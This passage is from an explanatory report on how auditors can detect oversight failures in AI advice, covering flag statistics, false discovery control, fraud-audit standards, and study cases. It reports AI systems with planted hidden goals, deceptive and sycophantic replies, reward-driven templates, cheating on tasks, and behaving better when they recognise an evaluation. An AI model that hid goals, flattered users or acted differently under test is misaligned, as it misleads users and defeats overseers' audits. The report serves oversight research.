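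The hidden goal affected what the model recommended. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. A single recommendation might look like ordinary health advice, but it is suspicious when the model repeats it to people who have no particular need for bottled water.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings with interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

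In Anthropic's example, an interpretability tool first led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The researchers also found that interpretability and searching the training data were key to solving the challenge. Repeated recommendations can therefore confirm a suspicion, but an auditor may need access to the model's internals or training data to form it.

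The researchers deliberately made the model misaligned and knew what the fault was, so this was not an oversight failure. Knowing the fault makes it possible to score auditors fairly, but planted faults may be unlike those that arise by accident. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same challenge it used to test them, so the 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model.

### Truthful replies that begin the same way

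A template can be a side effect of training and still reveal little about whether the answers are bad. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested a way of training models with help from a lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026). As a side check, they looked for signs that the models had learned stylistic tricks to increase their reward.

They showed batches of answers to another AI model, GPT-4o, and asked it for two scores from 0 to 1, one for oddities in the text, such as repeated or nonsensical words, and one for stylistic patterns, such as repeated openings and closings. The two scores averaged 0.30 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model they tested. Nearly all its replies opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then introduced a contrast with "However".

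Many of those replies were truthful. In one scenario, a hacker was pressuring the model to deny that a factory employed children. When a manager asked about labour compliance, the model began with its usual "Unfortunately" and said that the factory was employing children under 14 and that this broke the law.

The smallest Llama model scored lower, at 0.25, and its main habit was to end with an offer of more information. Yet its sample replies were deceptive. In a scenario where a legal document had gone missing before an audit, it replied to a lawyer that all the evidence was safely in the archives. An auditor who ranked these two models by how templated they were would have rated the Qwen model worse, although many of its replies were honest. Across the models tested, deceptive replies scored only slightly higher than honest ones on average, so the score would not distinguish deceptive replies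 from honest ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the small Qwen model learned a shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the reply contained. The scenarios may also have encouraged it to open with "Unfortunately", because each included a sensitive fact, usually a damaging one, and the word is a natural way to begin bad news. To find out how much of the habit came from the reward, an auditor would need to know how often the model opened this way before training.

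If the researchers are right, the reward signal was faulty because it reinforced a phrase as well as content. But the check for templates detected the habit in an experiment, and an honest reply that begins with "Unfortunately" is not evidence of a misaligned model. This case therefore does not show that repetition can reveal deception.

### What the cases have in common

Based on these cases, an auditor could look for repeated content that doesn't fit the request, starts suddenly, or is concentrated in one group or setting.

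| Case | Out of place | Sudden onset | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Yes | Grew with new model versions | Among Nerdy users |
| Gambling adverts | Yes | First reported in late January 2026 | At first, in long coding sessions |
| Grok | Yes | Within hours | Not reported |
| Bottled water | When nobody needs it | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Unfortunately" | No, it suits bad news | Not reported | In one small model |

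Content that doesn't fit the request is the clearest of these clues. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation calls for, and recommends comparing it with text written for similar purposes and readers. For example, mentions of goblins belong in help for a fantasy writer but probably not in help for a tax adviser. By this definition, the gambling adverts and Grok's monologues were tics almost anywhere they appeared, but "Unfortunately" was not obviously one.

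When and where a phrase is repeated mainly helps to narrow down the cause. Grok's sudden change pointed to a recent edit, whereas the concentration of repetition under the Nerdy personality led OpenAI to that personality's training. Repetition can also be concentrated in a type of situation. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports an analysis by the testing company Vals, which found that models swear mostly when they are stuck on a task. Developers could use the swearing to find failed tasks, even though it is not itself the fault.

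The investment plan given to both the retiree and the 25-year-old might show none of these clues. It fits the request, the assistant may have recommended it more than any other plan since release, and it would not be concentrated in one group. An auditor looking only for faults like the goblins would probably miss it.

Published cases over-represent faults that are funny, offensive or absurd, because those are the ones people share. People post screenshots of a chatbot that answers a question about HBO with a political rant. A retiree who receives a plan that looks sensible has no reason to share it, and she may not know that a stranger received the same one.

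For the same reason, no one can use these cases to calculate a detection rate, meaning the share of faults that repetition reveals. The calculation would require the number of faults nobody found. The goblins, the adverts and Grok might be three of four such faults in deployed assistants, or three of 300. The cases also don't show how often a suspicious repetition turns out to be harmless, since a company is unlikely to publish an investigation that found nothing.

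Planted faults avoid the first problem, because the researchers know how many there are. But the three successful teams out of four all examined the same model, and with so few teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues provide a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model, and could submit ten guesses, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appeared in ordinary replies. But the investigator knew that each model had something to find, and it could ask anything. An auditor who searches ordinary answers for repetition has neither advantage, so the 35.5% can't be used as the success rate of such a search.

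## How likely a flagged pattern is to be a failure

When a screening test flags a group of answers as too uniform, the chance that oversight has failed depends on how common such failures are, how often the test flags them, and how often it flags a group with nothing wrong. Nobody has measured these rates for uniform AI advice, so the examples below use invented ones.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the three rates. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a failure divided by the probability that there is none:

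odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of failures that the test flags, divided by the share of healthy cases that it flags. If the base rate is 1%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99.

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 groups of answers. Each group contains one assistant's advice on one subject to users with different needs, such as its investment plans for retirees and 25-year-olds. In 100 of the groups (1%) the pattern reflects an oversight failure, and the other 9,900 are healthy. The test flags 80% of the failures. The value of a flag then depends mostly on the false positive rate, the share of healthy groups that the test flags:

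| False positive rate | Failures flagged | Healthy groups flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flag is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 8 | 80 / 1,070 = 7.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 80 | 80 / 179 = 45% |

Calculating with odds gives the same results. In the first row, odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8 / (8 + 99), or 7.5%.

Catching more failures would help much less than reducing false positives. If the first test caught all 100 failures, the chance that a flagged pattern was a failure would rise only from 7.5% to 9.2%.

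Computer security has the same problem, because attacks are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argued that the false alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. An earlier version (Axelsson, 1999) estimated that this rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for a detector to be useful. In a simpler example from the UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection*, attacks make up 1% of traffic and the detector is 90% accurate, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

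### The nearest measured error rates

The closest measurements come from tests of AI judges that read one answer and decide whether it takes account of the user. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios written with the help of an AI model. Each has a conversation history, a new request and two answers, one that uses the history properly and one with a planted error. In 130 scenarios, the error was to ignore or underuse something relevant about the user, as in the retiree's case.

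The table applies Bayes' rule to their results for this kind of error, again assuming a 1% base rate. The human figures are averages for two people who judged a subset of 100 scenarios.

| Judge | Errors recognised | Good answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flag is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.3% | 24.6% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| GLM-5 | 54.6% | 12.2% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.5% | 10.9% | 5.4 | 5.1% |
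| Qwen3-32B | 19.2% | 2.5% | 7.7 | 7.2% |
| People | 94.4% | 5.5% | 17 | 15% |

Qwen3-32B missed four-fifths of the errors, but its flags were the most informative of any model's because it rarely flagged a good answer. The ratios may be slightly too low, because a judge got credit for recognising an error only if it identified the type, while any complaint about a good answer counted as a false alarm.

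When the judges saw only the user's latest request, without the history, they recognised 31.7% of these errors and wrongly flagged 22.1% of good answers. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a flag from a judge that hasn't been shown the history, such as the retiree's debt, is very weak evidence of an error.

Li and colleagues report similar error rates for their checklist method. On a second set of tasks, it rejected 72% of bad answers and 15% of good ones, a ratio of 4.8. Neither study tested a screen for uniformity, and Liu and colleagues warn against using their synthetic benchmark to certify judges for deployment. But at a base rate of 1%, even the human judges' flags would mostly be wrong.

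### How common failures are

The base rate is harder to find, because someone would have to investigate a random sample of cases, including those that no test had flagged. Published rates for other faults vary widely. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer, a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 Thinking would violate OpenAI's harassment policy in only about one output in 2,100 (99.9534% compliance).

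If a test has a likelihood ratio of 8, about 44% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 9%, but only 0.4% would be correct at OpenAI's rate for harassment. Neither base rate is for oversight failures, which also require a check that should have caught the fault.

An auditor can't use the share of flagged cases as the base rate either. In the first example the test flagged 10.7% of groups, although only 1% were failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed cases do. It recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction:

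base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

where f is the false positive rate and r is the share of failures that the test catches. With the invented figures, this gives (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.01, the correct answer. But if the auditor believed the false positive rate was 9.5% when it was really 10%, the estimate would be 1.7%. If they believed it was 10.5%, the estimate would be 0.3%. An auditor who wants to use the correction therefore has to measure false positives very precisely, on a large number of groups known to be healthy.

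A test's accuracy in one population can also be a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes a monitor that reads automatically written prompts and flags those that tell a model how to cheat at a task. In one setting, the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely or never led to cheating. Yet 95% of its flags were correct by the more lenient of two standards, because about nine in ten prompts led to cheating. If only 1% of prompts led to cheating and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

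*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misbehaviour, reports accuracy at a stated base rate of 8%. It considers a monitor informative if it catches at least three quarters of misbehaviour cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that just met this standard would be about 27 times as likely to flag a case with misbehaviour as one without it (a likelihood ratio of 27). If only 1% of cases involved misbehaviour, about 21% of that monitor's flags would be correct. The paper acknowledges that it borrowed the 8% figure from the rate of malicious requests by users.

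### Why uniformity alone is weak evidence

A test that flags every group with similar answers has a high false positive rate, because training, operators' settings and correct advice all make answers similar in healthy groups. Suppose 1% of 10,000 groups are failures, and 90% of failures and 60% of healthy groups look uniform. The auditor would flag 6,030 groups, of which 90 would be failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a flag raises the probability of failure only from 1% to about 1.5%.

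The test catches more failures than the tests in the first table, but its flags are not necessarily stronger evidence of failure. If every healthy group also looked uniform, the ratio would be below 1 and a flag would slightly reduce the probability of failure.

The ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate improves if the auditor flags only match rates above a baseline suited to the assistant's users, because many healthy groups are then no longer flagged. The test may miss some failures as a result, but it can still be much more useful. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 80% and the false positive rate falls from 60% to 10%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 8.

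### Adding a second test

If two tests are independent, the auditor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose the comparison with a baseline has a ratio of 8 and a paired test has a ratio of 6. Together they turn odds of 1 to 99 into 48 to 99, a probability of about 33%.

The first test flagged 80 failures and 990 healthy groups. If the paired test then flags 90% of those failures and 15% of those healthy groups, 72 failures and about 149 healthy groups remain, so about a third of the remaining groups are failures.

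Two tests are independent in this sense if a flag from one does not make a flag from the other more likely, either among healthy groups or among failures. Tests that use the same similarity score are not independent. For example, an auditor might first flag groups with a high average similarity and then flag groups in which many pairs score above 0.8. If a required risk warning has raised a healthy group's average, it has probably raised the number of high-scoring pairs too, so both tests are likely to flag the group by mistake.

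Suppose that, for this reason, the second test flags 60% of the 990 healthy groups instead of 15%. The remaining flags would be 72 failures and 594 healthy groups, so the probability of failure would be 11% instead of 33%. If the second test always agreed with the first, the probability would stay at 7.5%.

A paired test is more independent because it requires new answers to requests that differ in one fact. But a harmless cause, such as information missing from the auditor's standard form, could still affect both tests. So could an AI model that misreads the recommended plans, if the auditor uses it to extract the results for both. The best way to check is to run both tests on groups known to be healthy and count how often both raise a false alarm on the same group.

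### Searching thousands of phrases

An auditor who tracks thousands of phrases will flag some by chance, as in the earlier comparison of two months' answers. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing has really changed. If the auditor flags every phrase with a p-value below 0.001, about 10 of 10,000 unchanged phrases will be flagged. Most flags are therefore probably due to chance if the search returns 12, but few are if it returns 200.

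The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, each of the 10,000 phrases would need a p-value below 0.000005. This would miss many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are due to chance. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

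p-value at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × q

where q is the chosen limit. The auditor then flags the phrases at ranks 1 to k.

Suppose an auditor tests ten phrases with q set to 5%, so the limit is 0.005 at rank 1, 0.010 at rank 2, and so on. The smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.05. Rank 4 is the last rank whose p-value is below its limit, which is 0.020, so the auditor flags the first four phrases. The third is included even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its limit of 0.015. Bonferroni would flag only two phrases, and an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would flag five.

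The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Phrases can depend on one another in more complicated ways, because they overlap and because using one leaves less room in an answer for others. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that works under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values. A larger e-value means stronger evidence, and e-values average at most 1 when there is nothing to find. For an auditor to flag k of 10,000 phrases at a false discovery rate of 10%, each flagged phrase needs an e-value of at least 100,000 / k, which is 2,000 if the auditor flags 50 phrases.

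Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement, between about 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. The researchers next had the agents spend half their queries on finding patterns and half on testing them with fresh answers. After an e-value correction, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. A newer method, which adapts to the number of patterns tested, made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same target.

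Checking patterns against fresh data also reduced false findings in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for task features associated with a model's errors. The paper shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern found in the shuffled data was false. On one benchmark, a search that compared real features with 100 decoys found a pattern in 22.6% of shuffled datasets. Using 1,000 decoys lowered this to 9.8%, and also requiring the pattern to hold in data set aside beforehand lowered it to 3.7%.

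These corrections limit how many flagged patterns are due to chance, but they don't give the probability of an oversight failure, because a real pattern can be harmless. If a company adds a required risk warning, for example, the phrases in it will pass any statistical test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds that such searches depend on the prompts chosen, so they can miss rare faults however carefully the auditor controls false discoveries.

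### The cost of a mistake

How many false positives an auditor should tolerate depends on the losses from unnecessary investigations and missed failures. If an investigation costs c and finding a real failure prevents a loss of L, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above c / L.

Suppose a full investigation costs $5,000. The table shows what it would cost to find one failure with each of the invented tests:

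| Test | Flags | Failures among them | Cost per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw uniformity | 6,030 | 90 | $335,000 |
| 10% false positives | 1,070 | 80 | $67,000 |
| 1% false positives | 179 | 80 | $11,000 |

A flag with a 7.5% chance of being right can still be worth investigating if the possible failure is serious enough. Spending $67,000 to find each failure would be wasteful for goblin metaphors, but perhaps not for a plan that could ruin thousands of retirees.

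A cheap second test lowers the cost of investigating flagged groups. If the paired test costs $50 per group, the auditor spends $53,500 testing all 1,070 flagged groups and then fully investigates only the 221 or so that remain. The total cost falls from $5.35 million to about $1.16 million, or $16,000 per failure found. But the paired test also dismisses 8 of the 80 failures. It saves about $520,000 for each failure dismissed, so it is worthwhile unless a missed failure costs more than that.

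The same trade-off appears in existing monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour and found that most models that missed fewer cases raised more false alarms. False alarms waste time, and according to the Texas lecture, frequent ones can also lead people to ignore a system or turn it off.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers waiting before responding as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. An auditor could likewise wait to see whether a flag recurs the following week. If it does, chance is a less likely explanation, but a lasting harmless cause would also make it recur. If the failure is real, waiting also leaves users with bad advice for another week.

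### What to do after a flag

An auditor can reduce the cost by starting with the checks that are cheap and need no help from the developer:

1. Remove text that is meant to repeat, such as quoted questions and required warnings, and measure the similarity again. If it disappears, check only that the standard text suits the people who receive it.
2. Compare what remains with a matched baseline, such as human advisers' plans for the same clients or the match rate expected from the users' needs.
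3. Run paired tests on fresh answers, changing a fact that should matter and one that should not. If the advice changes appropriately with the relevant fact, the uniformity probably reflects similar users.
4. Find out when the pattern began and whether it is concentrated in one product, setting or group of users.
5. Ask the developer for the system prompts, the history of changes, the reward signals and the results of internal tests.

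The third step matters most for the retiree because it shows whether the assistant ignores her debt. The fourth narrows down where to look, as it did for OpenAI's goblins, but finding nothing at this step doesn't rule out a failure.

Only the fifth step can establish an oversight failure, because the auditor needs the developer's records to tell whether a check failed or never existed.

### Comparison with the fraud auditing standard

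Financial auditors have a formal procedure for this situation, set out in ISA 240 (Revised), the international standard on fraud in audits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published the full text as *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). The standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies that use the calendar year, it first covers the 2027 accounts. The British version takes effect on the same date, according to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*.

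The standard treats duplication as a reason to look further. It gives duplicated serial numbers as an example of something that may make an auditor doubt a document, and an auditor who has such doubts must investigate. It also suggests searching payroll records by computer for duplicate addresses or bank accounts. But it distinguishes these signs from proof, and it leaves others to decide whether fraud occurred in the legal sense. It sets no probability at which suspicion becomes a finding, leaving that to professional judgement.

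Once auditors identify or suspect fraud, they must find out enough to judge how it affects the audit. They question managers, ordinarily at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and assess any investigation or remedy the company has undertaken. If the matter is "clearly inconsequential", they can stop there. Otherwise they decide whether they need further procedures and whether earlier audits are affected. If they find that fraud has made the accounts wrong, they must also determine whether the company's controls were deficient and reconsider how far to trust what managers have told them.

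Much of this would suit an audit of AI advice. Under the standard, an error in the accounts is separate from a weakness in the controls, and an AI auditor should likewise separate bad advice from a failed check. Under its guidance, auditors also consider whether a remedy deals with the root cause. By that test, retiring ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was not enough, because references to goblins had already entered the next model's training. Before finishing, auditors must also consider whether they have enough evidence, and they must document their findings and how they reached their conclusions.

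The main differences concern intent and access. The standard defines fraud as an intentional act involving deception, whereas an assistant can give everyone the same plan without anyone intending it. Financial auditors also question managers near the start, while the sequence above leaves the developer until last because an outsider may get no answer. The standard lists denying auditors access to records as a possible sign of fraud, but an AI developer that refuses to show an outsider its reward signals may simply be protecting trade secrets. Without those signals, the outsider could still report that the retiree's plan ignores her debt, but could not establish which check, if any, had failed.

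## Faults that a search for uniformity misses

Groups of answers that a screening test doesn't flag can still contain failures. In the earlier example with a 10% false positive rate, the test left 8,930 of the 10,000 groups unflagged, and 20 of these, or about 0.2%, were failures. But that example assumed that the test catches 80% of failures of every kind. Suppose half the failures are hidden, meaning they produce no uniformity, so the test flags them at the same 10% rate as healthy groups. It then misses 10 of the 50 visible failures and 45 of the 50 hidden ones, and failures make up 0.6% of the unflagged groups. The chance that a group contains a hidden failure is 0.5% both before and after a clean result, so the result is no evidence that hidden failures are absent.

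### The same stance in different words

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic in answers that could otherwise have little in common. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model urged them to act on impulse.

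Most of OpenAI's checks had favourable results. Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked fine. It judged its trials with users by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model could do well on all of these. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. It edited the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

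A search for copied text would probably have missed the change, because praise for a business idea and sympathy for a grudge use different words. Labelling each answer's stance would have worked better. Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 requests to the old and new versions, and a judge classes 60% of the old answers and 75% of the new ones as validating the user. The standard error of the difference is no more than about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 15-point rise. The auditor should use the same requests for both versions because the new version's users might otherwise have had better ideas.

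The update could even have scored well on an ordinary paired test. If one user is inclined to leave a job and another to stay, a sycophantic assistant encourages both. The advice differs a lot between them, which looks like input sensitivity, but the difference comes from their opinions, not their circumstances.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) presents a set of tests for this habit. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to present to others. It found that models responding to requests for advice protected the user's face far more often than people did, and that the preference data developers use in post-training implicitly reward this. In one test, models were given both sides of a moral conflict, each told by the person involved. In 48% of cases, the models told both people they were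 not in the wrong.

Suppose a woman gave her brother $5,000. She calls it a loan, he calls it a gift, and each asks the assistant who is right. It tells her that she is entitled to ask for the money back, and tells him that he had every reason to treat it as a present. The methods described so far would perform very differently on these two answers:

| Check | What it would find | Fault caught? |
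|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Few words in common | No |
| Extracted recommendation | "Ask for the money" and "keep the money" | No |
| Stance label | Both answers support the user | Only as a pattern across many users |
| Paired test that changes the amount | Possibly a sensible change in the advice | No |
| Paired test that changes who is asking | Each sibling is in the right | Yes |

The result of the last test may have an innocent explanation, since sometimes neither party has done anything wrong. To rule this out, the auditor can describe the same dispute in the third person and ask who is at fault. If the assistant blames the brother in that version but clears him when he is the one asking, its judgment depends on who is asking.

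### Arguments against each user's own view

A chatbot can also slant its answers in opposite directions for different users, so that the slants cancel out when an auditor pools the answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters from three US states to use a custom-built chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, they secretly instructed the model, through the system prompt, to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular unconditional payment to everyone) whenever a conversation about a topic such as jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. The model could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two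 sentences. The other two groups used the chatbot for eight weeks without the instruction, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Most people in the covert group supported a basic income, so the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against it with 903 users and for it with 519, picking a side at random for users with no view. However, the chatbot worked in arguments in favour more easily. Basic income came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per user when the chatbot was told to support it and 1.8 when it was told to oppose it. That makes about 1,560 conversations under instructions to support it and 1,630 under instructions to oppose it, a split of 49% to 51%.

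An auditor who pooled the conversations could easily conclude that the chatbot was even-handed, although it was instructed to oppose every user who had a view. The arguments themselves may be split less evenly, since the chatbot did not argue its assigned side in every mention.

Sorting the answers by the user's opinion would reveal the slant, as would a paired test in which only the user's stated opinion differs. But the researchers had learned participants' views from a survey and attached the instruction to the participants' accounts. If a company did the same using views inferred from past conversations, an auditor's new account might never trigger the instruction, so the auditor would need test accounts with a conversation history.

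Counting topics would have been an easier way to detect the covert persuasion. The chatbot argued the assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person in the covert group, compared with 0.01 in the control group. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, so a phrase count could have flagged the jump, as one did for goblins, even though the arguments for and against roughly balanced. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent audits could notice when its answers to the same prompts become more political. A phrase count would not help if a chatbot slanted only its answers to questions people already ask, such as how to invest.

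The covert campaign barely changed attitudes, moving them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a vote, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation shifted it by 21.

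Few people received much of the covert message. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen to create more openings. By the end, 40% still had not encountered it. When the subject came up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion. The third of users with the most openings in their earlier conversations received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

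These results are less reassuring about advice that people ask for. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot and secretly instructed the chatbot either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the later covert campaign. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by nine. Someone who asks where to put their savings has raised the subject themselves and may act on the answer the same day. An auditor would have found the pilot's slant much more easily, because everyone who got the one-sided version got the same slant.

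### Assistants that behave differently under test

All these checks assume that the auditor sees the same behaviour as ordinary users, but the auditor may be testing a different product. Researchers often send questions through an API, a connection meant for software, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two and notes that companies commonly optimise consumer apps for warmth and rapport, which overlap with sycophancy. An auditor who finds no sycophancy through the API should therefore repeat at least some of the requests in the app.

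The model may also recognise the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

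This figure shows how often the model thought about testing, but not whether it acted differently as a result. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the readouts linked the model's treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

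In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

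*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect. Results shifted in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

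If this also holds for advice, the model's behaviour in an audit will depend on what it infers the auditor wants. Invented clients are easy to recognise, because a thousand neat profiles that differ in one fact do not read like the messages people type. A model that infers the auditor is checking for hospital debts will be sure to mention them. Suppose it classifies 90% of invented clients as tests and adjusts the plan for debt in 95% of those cases, but in only 60% of the cases it classifies as real. The paired test will measure an adjustment rate of about 92%, while real retirees get the right treatment 60% of the time.

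A wrong guess by the model about what the auditor is testing could have the opposite effect. If the model thinks the auditor is checking whether it gives financial advice without a licence, it may send every client the same cautious paragraph. The auditor would then report uniform advice that ordinary users never see.

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes conversations from an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening unchanged and has the new model write the next response. For undesired behaviours whose rate changed by at least half in GPT-5.4, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*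 (2026) lists this kind of simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

An outside auditor could adapt the method by taking a donated conversation in which someone mentions a debt, making a copy without the debt, and requesting the next answer to each version. The auditor would also have to remove related details from later messages, since a remaining reference to "the hospital" would reveal the edit.

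### Judges that share the model's habits

Many checks in an audit rely on a second AI model to extract recommendations, label stances or decide whether a plan suits the client. If this judge model shares the audited model's habits, it may fail to flag them. For example, a judge that tends to validate users could label a validating answer as neutral, and the stance count would miss the pattern.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they make the same mistakes. Simple agreement would not do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

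similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and when both are wrong they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. The published measure works the same way but uses the probability each model gives to every option, which contains more information than its final choice.

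Goel and colleagues compared judges with dozens of models on academic questions and found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, an auditor who switches to a better judge may miss fewer faults overall but more of the faults that the judge shares with the assistant.

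The models in these experiments are now old, and questions with one correct answer are very different from investment advice. But shared habits could be even harder to notice in advice, which has no answer key. If the assistant and the judge were both trained on the same popular articles about saving, both may rate putting four-fifths of savings in stocks as sensible for anyone who doesn't need the money this year.

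Suppose an assistant gives 100 clients unsuitable plans, and a judge with unrelated habits misses 20 of them. Another judge shares the assistant's preference for the plan in 70 of the cases and passes all of those. If it also misses a fifth of the other 30, it passes 76 unsuitable plans. Adding a second judge with the same preference would only reduce this to about 71, even if the two judges' other mistakes were independent.

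An auditor can test for this problem by adding known bad plans, written in the assistant's usual style, to those the judge reviews. Human advisers should also check a sample of both the plans the judge passed and those it flagged. People can find problems that AI judges miss. For example, human raters thought Kumar and colleagues' retrained advice model was more likely to cause harm.

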